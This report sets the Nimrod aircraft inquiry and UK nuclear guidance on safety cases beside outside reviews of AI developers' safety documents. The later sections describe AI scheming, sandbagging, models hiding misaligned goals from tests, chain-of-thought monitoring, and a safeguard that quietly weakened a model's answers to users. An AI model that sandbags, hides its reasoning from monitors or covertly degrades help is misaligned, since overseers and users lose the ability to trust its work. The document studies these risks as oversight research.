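# Document length, complexity and strategic drafting as obstacles to challenging safety cases

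## What nuclear regulators and the Nimrod inquiry found in long safety cases

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the Nimrod inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft to teach its inspectors how safety cases go wrong. An appendix to ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide in force since June 2026, reproduces the inquiry's list of faults, and ONR advises inspectors to read the original chapters. The inquiry followed one safety case from commissioning to the fire it should have prevented. ONR also has its own list of faults, drawn from routine assessment of nuclear sites.

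### The loss of XV230

XV230 was a Nimrod MR2, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, and in October 1969 it became the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006 it was flying a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave (2013), the barrister who led the inquiry, later gave the timings to an oil industry conference in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling, the crew received two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. Within a minute the aircraft lost pressure, and within two the camera operator reported flames from the rear of the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier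 crew saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic suppression system.

In the Nimrod accident, fuel had met a hot pipe called the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in the air. According to an account by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct ran through the bottom of a bay close to fuel piping. Its temperature was about 400 degrees. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning pack to the same hot-air system in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought that the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next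 most likely source.

BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so some doubt about the fuel source is fair. There is much less doubt about the duct. The RAF's Board of Inquiry named it as the source of ignition, and the British air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center both confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

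### A safety case that its reviewers did not read

Regulations from September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft and other military platforms. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun. It ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry figures reported in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence office that managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

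*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009; executive summary also available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) reports that BAE Systems had to identify and assess each hazard but left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Many of the open entries carried only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The work was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, Haddon-Cave told a conference of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

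The project team then had to resolve the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. It rated H73 "Tolerable". No part of the safety case addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in that bay. In November 2004, while this work was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

QinetiQ's failures are the most relevant to independent review. It never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, where its people asked no intelligent questions. Later it signed off BAE Systems' work "without even having read any of the BAE Systems Reports". The customer's project team did little better. It gave the task to a relatively junior manager, departed from its own safety management plan, did not read the reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent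 safety adviser to audit the case.

The safety case was also hard to access. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it, and hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft and its maintainers were based, knew it existed. The people most likely to recognise a leaking fuel coupling next to a hot pipe had no practical way to check the document that should have described this hazard.

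Length contributed less to this failure than the Nimrod case's reputation suggests. The fact that 40% of the hazards were open would have stopped the sign-off, and it can be stated in one short sentence. Haddon-Cave faulted both the project team and QinetiQ for not reading the reports, which implies that a reader would have found the gap in them. QinetiQ's staff never opened the bulky reports and relied instead on a short, persuasive presentation that misled them.

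Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a "general malaise", a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The bulk of the safety case indirectly reinforced this assumption, because four years of work and a large set of reports look like confirmation to people who already believe the aircraft is safe.

Haddon-Cave also examined pressures from higher up in the ministry. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes a ministry that was constantly reorganised after the 1998 Strategic Defence Review and had a target of cutting logistics costs by 20%. In the same year, a review team had warned about conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet, but officials dismissed the warning as crew-room talk without evidence. One witness called the project team leader's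 job "awesome" in its scope, and the leader said he had felt "abandoned" once the ministry removed the tier of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave held that these pressures partly explained the personal failures but did not excuse them. He criticised ten individuals: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two heads of defence logistics. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised on behalf of the Ministry of Defence and accepted that it had failed in its duty.

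### Twelve shortcomings and six principles

The government asked the Nimrod inquiry to assess how safety cases in general came to be written, as well as to account for the loss of one aircraft. The terms of reference appear in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave responded in Chapter 22 of the review with a list of twelve shortcomings in military safety cases.

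In the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave found safety cases too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail. He said that bulk helped consultants to justify their invoices and gave a report its "thud factor". He also found that the language was obscure and that minor hazards got the same space and treatment as catastrophic ones. For a reviewer, this equal treatment may be worse than length, because a reader can understand every page and still not know which hazards could destroy the aircraft.

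Project teams routinely handed safety cases to consultants who had little practical knowledge of the equipment and in some cases had perhaps never seen it. One BAE Systems employee working on the Nimrod case called the output "bumpf". Operators and maintainers contributed little or nothing, and the cost was out of proportion to the risks. For old aircraft, the work became what Haddon-Cave called archaeology, in which authors collected design and compliance papers from decades past and described the aircraft as designed, without accounting for age and wear. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the Nimrod case as a search for historical documents in place of fresh analysis. A safety case compiled this way can become very long without anyone having inspected the No. 7 tank bay.

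The other criticisms on the list concern the purpose and checking of safety cases. Authors wrote for compliance, in a mechanical format, and tended to give the answer the customer wanted. In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared the documents. Authors argued that a platform was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, which made the exercise a self-fulfilling prophecy. Auditors examined the process but not the substance, and finished cases sat on shelves.

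Little of this was new in 2009. Lord Cullen, who reported on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash from 2001 onwards, had already noted a tendency for railway safety cases to become bureaucratic. He thought it was enough for a safety case to identify the methods used and where to find the details. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

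Haddon-Cave also listed seven "traps" from a 2008 article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. Several can make even a short safety case hard to challenge. In the "approximation to the truth", a chart shows all identified hazards as acceptably mitigated, but the hazard log it cites is less clear-cut. An "apologetic safety case" is an attempt to justify a known defect because redesign would cost too much. The "illusion of pictures" is the confidence that people get from large coloured diagrams, such as charts in Goal Structuring Notation, which presents a safety argument as a tree of goals with the supporting evidence beneath. Haddon-Cave had seen such charts that were yards long. Kelly also described an imbalance of skills, in which organisations can usually find someone to build a safety case but too often have nobody able to challenge its assumptions.

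The review recommended that safety cases follow six principles, with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" means that the organisation running the equipment writes the case itself, with front-line operators and maintainers in a major role. Haddon-Cave recommended one concise case for each type of aircraft or platform, kept throughout its life and supported by a single risk register. He wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", because calling something a safety case presupposes that it is safe. His York advisers had similarly argued that, since no system is absolutely safe, a case should claim that "the risks are controlled" and state plainly where more work is needed.

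Two of the six principles, "succinct" and "document-lite", concern the volume of documentation, but neither sets a numerical limit. The Nimrod Review itself has 587 pages. *Insufficient leadership* (2009), on the blog EU Referendum, accused journalists of leaving out this fact. Yet ONR recommends the review to inspectors as well structured and readable, with good summaries at the start of each chapter, and tells them which four chapters deal with safety cases. A long document can evidently serve a busy reader if it has clear summaries and the reader knows which parts to read.

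### What the armed forces adopted

Haddon-Cave says the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to regulate military flying, and the MAA included the lessons in its teaching. Its manual of air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod Safety Case and on Kelly's traps. The manual builds a case around five elements: the context, the management of hazards, compliance with regulations, an effective safety management system, and confidence in the case itself. Confidence is the useful addition for a reviewer, because authors can record there how sure they are and others can check it for doubts.

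The proposed change of name did not take hold at the MAA, where the manual and the regulation behind it both keep the term "safety case". Elsewhere in defence, the Ministry of Defence's procedure for safety cases has separate headings for the depth of the report, the review and approval of assumptions, and what to do if the case concludes that the system is not safe enough. The last of these is a direct response to the complaint about self-fulfilling prophecies.

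There is little evidence on whether safety cases became better at exposing hazards as a result. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Ibrahim Habli and colleagues set out the research still to be done. Researchers would have to establish which needs safety cases serve, then work out how they meet or fail to meet those needs, and then choose methods and settings that could yield evidence of efficacy and efficiency. The need for such basic work suggests that no one had a before-and-after measure of the Nimrod reforms. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, counts confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and treating safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. He expects most improvement from changes to the process of writing a case and less from new notations and tools. The weaknesses he names are close to those in Haddon-Cave's list,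 which suggests that adopting the vocabulary did not remove them.

### The nuclear regulator's list of common problems

ONR decides whether to grant permission partly on the basis of safety cases that nuclear operators write. Its inspectors therefore read a great many of them, and most concern plants that have had no accident. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), Issue 7.1 of ONR's guide, has an appendix listing problems that inspectors have met. The June 2026 guide replaced that text and shortened the list. The table compares the two versions on the items that affect a reader's chances of finding a mistake.

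| Problem | ONR, 2022 | ONR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top document | Excessive detail makes it needlessly long and hides the main claims. Authors repeat material, or paste it in where a reference would do | Excessive detail, from poor summarising |
| Trail to the evidence | Hard to follow from the top document. Parts of the case contradict one another, so that arguments become ambiguous or collapse | Hard to understand, ambiguous or inconsistent |
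| Many separate documents | Reviewers approve each one individually, and people assume that the whole is sound once every part has a signature | Documents that do not work together as a whole |
| Language | A technical dissertation that neglects its users | Highly technical language that users cannot follow |
| Tone | A "good news culture" that underplays difficulties or argues them away | A "good news culture" that obfuscates difficulties, underplays them or argues them away |
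| Risk calculations | Impressive analysis on insufficient or unreliable data, with no warning in the summary | Calculations that serve to justify "doing nothing", with no mention of their limits |

Piecemeal approval is perhaps the least obvious item. A large nuclear safety case consists of many reports, which specialists write and check over months or years. Each specialist can do this properly and still miss a contradiction between reports, because no single report contains it. Once the last report is signed, the operator treats the whole set as fit for purpose. ONR also describes cases in which every expected element is present but nothing shows how the parts fit together. Limiting the length of individual reports would not fix that, and might make it worse if authors split the reports further to meet the limit.

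The "good news culture" is a fault of attitude that shows in how safety cases are drafted. ONR's inspectors found that expert judgements in safety cases were usually positive, requiring no more work or money, and that problems were moved into a forward action plan with uncertain dates. The 2022 guide offered a rule for reversing the burden of proof: "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". It also distinguished a technically sound case from one that is fit for purpose, since a submission can be correct throughout and still not meet the needs of the people who have to use it.

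ONR says that the 2026 guide makes no fundamental change to the standards it expects, apart from new guidance on using artificial intelligence to prepare cases. However, the 2022 text often explained how a fault arises, for example when authors paste in material they should refer to, or when managers assume a case is sound as a whole because it has all its signatures. The shorter 2026 text mostly describes the symptoms without these explanations. It also omits an item on early assumptions that later sections treat as fact. ONR did add the word "obfuscated" to its description of how authors handle difficulties, which comes closer than anything in the earlier list to accusing them of being deliberately unclear.

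The new guide is part of a wider campaign. In 2025 the government received *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce instructed to find radical reforms that would help nuclear projects get built without compromising safety. In response, ONR announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that safety cases should return to their original purpose as practical documents for operators to use, because too many had existed mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. ONR has extended the reset to its Safety Assessment Principles, the standards behind all its guides. Consultation on the principles closed in September 2026, and the final text is due in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

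The reset is meant to save money and time as much as to improve clarity. These goals can be compatible, since an operator who stops repeating the same analysis in five documents saves money and removes four chances of inconsistency. But ONR writes that a safety case should first meet the operator's needs and should also allow for independent review. An operator who wants a usable manual can do without the record of rejected options and doubtful data that a reviewer looking for errors needs most. A simplified case may therefore make the plant easier to run but the claim that it is safe harder to dispute.

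Nuclear reviews give some idea of how long serious scrutiny takes. Operators must reassess each facility periodically, normally every ten years. In ONR's typical programme for a high-hazard site, the operator has a plan ready about two years before it submits the review and has identified the main areas for improvement a year before. If ONR chooses to assess the submission, it delivers its findings about nine months after receiving it and confirms its decision at about one year. The operator finishes the outstanding work roughly three years after submission. ONR gives these periods in calendar time, without page counts or inspectors' hours, so we cannot tell from them how much reading an inspector does for each error found. Even so, a regulator with statutory powers, technical specialists and a decade between reviews allows itself about nine months to examine one facility.

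### What an inquiry can show

Like other accident inquiries, Haddon-Cave's worked backwards, in this case from a single loss to the weaknesses that led to it. This method is good at showing how failures happen. It established that an independent adviser can sign a safety case unread, and that a hazard can stay open on a list that everyone believes is closed. But it has no comparison group, because some long safety cases presumably led a reviewer to a fault in time, and those aircraft or plants never had an inquiry.

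His central conclusion is also a judgement about events that did not happen. He wrote that competent and careful authors would have identified the fire risks and dealt with them, and that XV230 would then have survived. The first claim is persuasive because H73 was already on the list, but the second depends on people acting on what they read. When the project team had to rate H73, it called a catastrophic fire risk tolerable. The same team, still believing that the aircraft was safe anyway, might have responded the same way to a short, clear case.

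Haddon-Cave drew twelve parallels between the losses of the Nimrod and the space shuttle Columbia, among them cuts, outsourcing, organisational turmoil and optimism bred by past success. Document length is not one of the twelve, but "PowerPoint engineering", a complaint about putting technical matters into slides, is. He separately recommended that the ministry discourage PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch when they should think. The inquiry gave safety engineers the phrase "thud factor", but its findings are also a warning against too much compression.

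The agreement between rail, defence and nuclear sources is only partial confirmation, because the sources are not independent. Haddon-Cave cited Cullen and Kelly, and ONR reprints Haddon-Cave and Kelly beside its own experience, so the phrase "bureaucratic length" in several sources may reflect a single judgement. ONR's own list has a broader base, because its inspectors also see cases that never end in disaster, but it does not record how many submissions had an overloaded top document, how often inspectors found an error despite it, or how often they found one only later. Haddon-Cave never concluded from Nimrod that safety cases do not work. He told nuclear engineers in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable" when people used them properly, though that judgement also rests on experience, not a count. The regulator's assessment files are the natural place to look for a count, since they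 could be sorted by the length of each submission, the faults inspectors raised and the stage at which they raised them.

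## What outside reviewers found in frontier AI safety documents

AI developers publish two kinds of document that partly serve as safety cases: system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release, and risk reports, which present a developer's argument about how large a given risk from its models is. Outside reviewers have examined several of these documents, and also a research paper that Google DeepMind researchers presented as a safety case. The reviewers recorded the faults they found and roughly how long the work took, so we can ask how much of their difficulty came from length.

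### How long the documents are

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, had 319 pages at its release in June. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 232 pages, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has 77, and Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3 has 26. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has 186 pages, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it. The last item in the contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, is an appendix section on page 210. Reviewers regularly have more to read, because Anthropic publishes a card with each release and expects to issue a new risk report every three to six months.

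Much of a long card has little bearing on whether the model is safe enough to use. In the revised Fable 5 card, the table of contents fills seven pages, capability benchmarks fill 56, and an assessment of the model's welfare fills 34. Anthropic's evaluations for catastrophic risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy fill 42 pages, and another 119 cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

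Readers of those 42 pages also need other documents, because Anthropic assesses a new model by how it changes the latest risk assessment. To understand Fable 5's alignment risk, they have to go back to an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. For the reasons behind the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, Anthropic refers them to its launch post. This suits people who have kept up with the earlier documents. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card, found it helpful to see alignment risk set out as a list of changes. He also admitted that with 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things".

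### DeepMind's shorter safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They argued that to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. They used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

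*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside team examined that safety case. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the case's top-level claim, meaning its overall conclusion, before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team had little other contact with the company. Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and noted concerns, and then the group compared notes.

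The reviewers thought the paper unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release. DeepMind had set out the structure of its argument, shown how far it depended on tests, published those tests and named some ways the argument could fail.

Even so, the reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered because DeepMind's authors never defined "severe harm". In another paper, the company had described it as harm significant to humanity and left society to decide what qualified. The reviewers held that nobody can review a safety case until the developer fully defines the property it claims, so they supplied their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

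The case applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not explain whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. DeepMind also provided no model of the system, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim concerned the language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. They could not determine whether the case supported the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise.

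The evidence was also weaker than the claims. For each group of tests, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The reviewers reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). It also offered only an analogy to support its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

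The DeepMind case is fairly short, and its main argument fits in a few sentences. This probably helped the reviewers find its faults, but they still lacked the definitions and the description of the system. They spent part of their four person-months producing material they would have expected from DeepMind, including an analysis of how an internally deployed model might cause harm. They wrote that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before going on.

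Some of this criticism depends on the standard the reviewers chose. They judged the paper as support for a deployment decision, which it may never have been. They also checked it against Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six reviewers, helped devise. A research paper can reasonably leave out a full hazard analysis. Leaving terms undefined is harder to excuse, because a reader then cannot tell what would count as a counterexample to the top-level claim.

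### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has had much better access than the DeepMind reviewers. Its first review was of a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the models that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the review as a pilot for a possible accountability process.

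According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft of its report with METR on 20 August 2025 and the last version on 26 October. METR saw the full text without redactions, a draft of an internal review, and sample data from alignment tests. It asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions and interviewed one employee to check the answers.

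In one of those answers, Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This matters because Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning, and a model penalised in training for certain thoughts may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, discovered that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

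An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, 17 minor and six significant. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed 12, nine minor and three significant, and some of the 12 were new. Anthropic also settled some points outside the report, in conversation or in writing. The count may therefore fall because a developer supplied better reasoning or because it dropped a disputed sentence.

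METR also raised a minor issue about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. Anthropic supported the claim with evaluation results, impressions from informal early tests, and an argument from continuity with earlier models, but METR could not tell how much weight each carried. It asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. Later reviewers with limited time especially need this information because it shows them which errors would affect the result.

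METR also assessed the redactions in the pilot report. They were small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered topics such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR found the redactions justified on balance, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the withheld information about how its models differ in capability, and Anthropic did so.

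The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February and a revised report on 3 March, and METR asked the company more than two dozen questions. This time there were five redactions, four of them labelled as intellectual property. METR thought that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside.

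Anthropic's revision led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) still recommends reading its review of the February draft, because it reflects the report as the reviewers first received it.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

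In several places, METR withdrew or downgraded an issue because of private correspondence that Anthropic did not reflect in its report, so people reading only the report could not take it into account. One such exchange concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

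### A survey of 16 employees

The clearest example of a checkable error comes from METR's work on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the work of its researchers. Because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

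In its March review, METR compared this statement with Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6. Three of the 16 respondents had at first called such a replacement likely, and two had said it was already possible. The number giving these answers fell to zero only after Anthropic followed up with them.

METR then spent 6 March to 27 April reviewing the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and this time Anthropic gave it the survey questions. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Employees also learned from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to help rule a capability threshold in or out.

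One of the five employees never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. It proposed more accurate wording, which said that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and removed the issue from its updated review.

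METR still considered the evidence in the risk report inadequate to support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated research. Anthropic's sentence about the survey was short and easy to understand, but METR could show that the sentence was wrong only because METR had the questionnaire and an account of the follow-up.

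METR had this access under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. In March METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic requested no redactions in the later review, and METR says it wants to limit future publication checks to redactions. METR has also begun to write its own assessments instead of only responding to a developer's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

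### The hidden safeguard in the Fable 5 card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When these detected a risky request, a less powerful model answered it and the user received a notice. According to a passage in the model's card, Fable 5 would also give deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without the user knowing.

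*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work through methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal processing. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

One commenter in *System Card*, a Hacker News thread about the document, quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the card there. By then another reader had already reached a list of blocked web addresses in the appendix. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a backlash began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

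Goldman and Mowshowitz both called the paragraph "buried", but its position in the card does not quite support this. It was in Section 1.5, "Novel safeguards", which appears in the contents list and, in the revised edition, falls on the second and third pages of the introduction. However, Anthropic left it out of the places where busy people look. The executive summary mentions only safeguards for "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn" and then described those for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor). A few days after release, the post did not mention the limits on AI development.

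Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, while developers who connect their own software to the model would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn how to get round it, so it has to be robust, whereas the company could target a hidden one more narrowly and interrupt fewer harmless requests (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It accepted that it had made the wrong trade-off.

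It then rewrote Section 1.5 and listed the changes in a changelog dated 11 June. A second entry, from 25 June, corrected the executive summary of the catastrophic risk assessment. For 16 days, the summary had put alignment risk at "low" while the body of the card put it at "very low".

Outside readers found the hidden safeguard easily because Anthropic had described it in plain words and thousands of developers had a personal interest in whether their tool was quietly failing them. A weak inference about biological risk would offer neither advantage. The episode shows that a crowd can quickly search 319 pages for something it cares about, but we cannot count the passages that nobody noticed.

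### Length, vagueness and missing material

Neither METR nor the DeepMind reviewers listed length among their objections. Of the 12 issues in METR's published 2025 review, ten concerned the strength of Anthropic's reasoning and two concerned missing information. The objections to the reasoning are in one way a good sign, because METR had to follow the argument to raise them. But these were organised teams with weeks or months to work. Length is a bigger obstacle for people like Mowshowitz, who work through a card in the days after a release. Someone who skips a page cannot report what was wrong with it, so reviewers' complaints will tend to understate what length conceals.

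Vague wording also hampered the experts. Anthropic claimed in 2025 that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR asked how complex a task had to be and suggested stating complexity as a length of time. Three of the six minor issues that METR dropped in March 2026 concerned sentences whose reasoning Anthropic had not explained, or a passage that combined two separate claims. Such faults seem easy to fix when reviewers can raise them with the developer. Anthropic delivered its revised report six days after receiving METR's draft review. The DeepMind reviewers had no such exchange and had to write their own definition of severe harm.

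In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's August 2026 risk report "a rough one to fully get through", although he welcomed how much the company had disclosed. Most of his difficulties were with the argument. Several steps were true by definition, such as the division of risk into known misalignment and two kinds of unknown misalignment, and he doubted that anyone could measure the quantities involved. As an outsider, he found many later claims hard to evaluate. He thought that in several places Anthropic conceded a version of his objection without changing its conclusion. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, can demand an outside review of these reports but had not asked for one, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also noted.

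Missing material was the most serious obstacle, because careful reading could not make up for it. The DeepMind reviewers could see that a system description was missing and say so. But METR could not have seen from the risk report that one survey response was missing, or from the pilot report that Anthropic was mistaken about its training. In the August report, rud.is notes, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological misuse. No outside reader could have found that gap in the company's earlier documents, because the company had not noticed it either.

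## The case for long documents

The first argument for leaving length alone is that missing material hampered METR and the DeepMind reviewers more than length did. A reviewer can check only what the developer supplies. Suppose a developer reports that its model did badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge. To judge that result, an outsider needs to know what the questions were, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how its answers were graded. A safety case that covers several risks needs these details for every test, which makes it long.

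A page limit also forces someone to choose what to drop, and the only people who know the whole record are usually those who want the model approved. Even an honest team can leave out something important, because a team that already believes its model is safe will tend to see an odd result as noise and cut it first. Readers of the shortened document don't see what was cut, so they cannot judge whether it mattered.

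Authors also misjudge what will matter to readers. An editor working to a page limit could reasonably have cut the passage on Fable 5's hidden safeguard as a minor detail, and readers would not have known to object to the safeguard.

### Short and late AI reports

Google released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, the company's name for its system cards. On 2 April it said a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published it, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had also been late that year, publishing the card for its Deep Research model weeks after the release.

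Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long and appeared about three weeks after the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He particularly criticized the lack of results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the full release. The first would be much more worrying, and he could not rule it out from the card.

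Google called it "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that Google's policy was to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, once the family was generally available. A longer report followed in late June. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in August of a breach of trust over the delay.

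Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Yet OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding a model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

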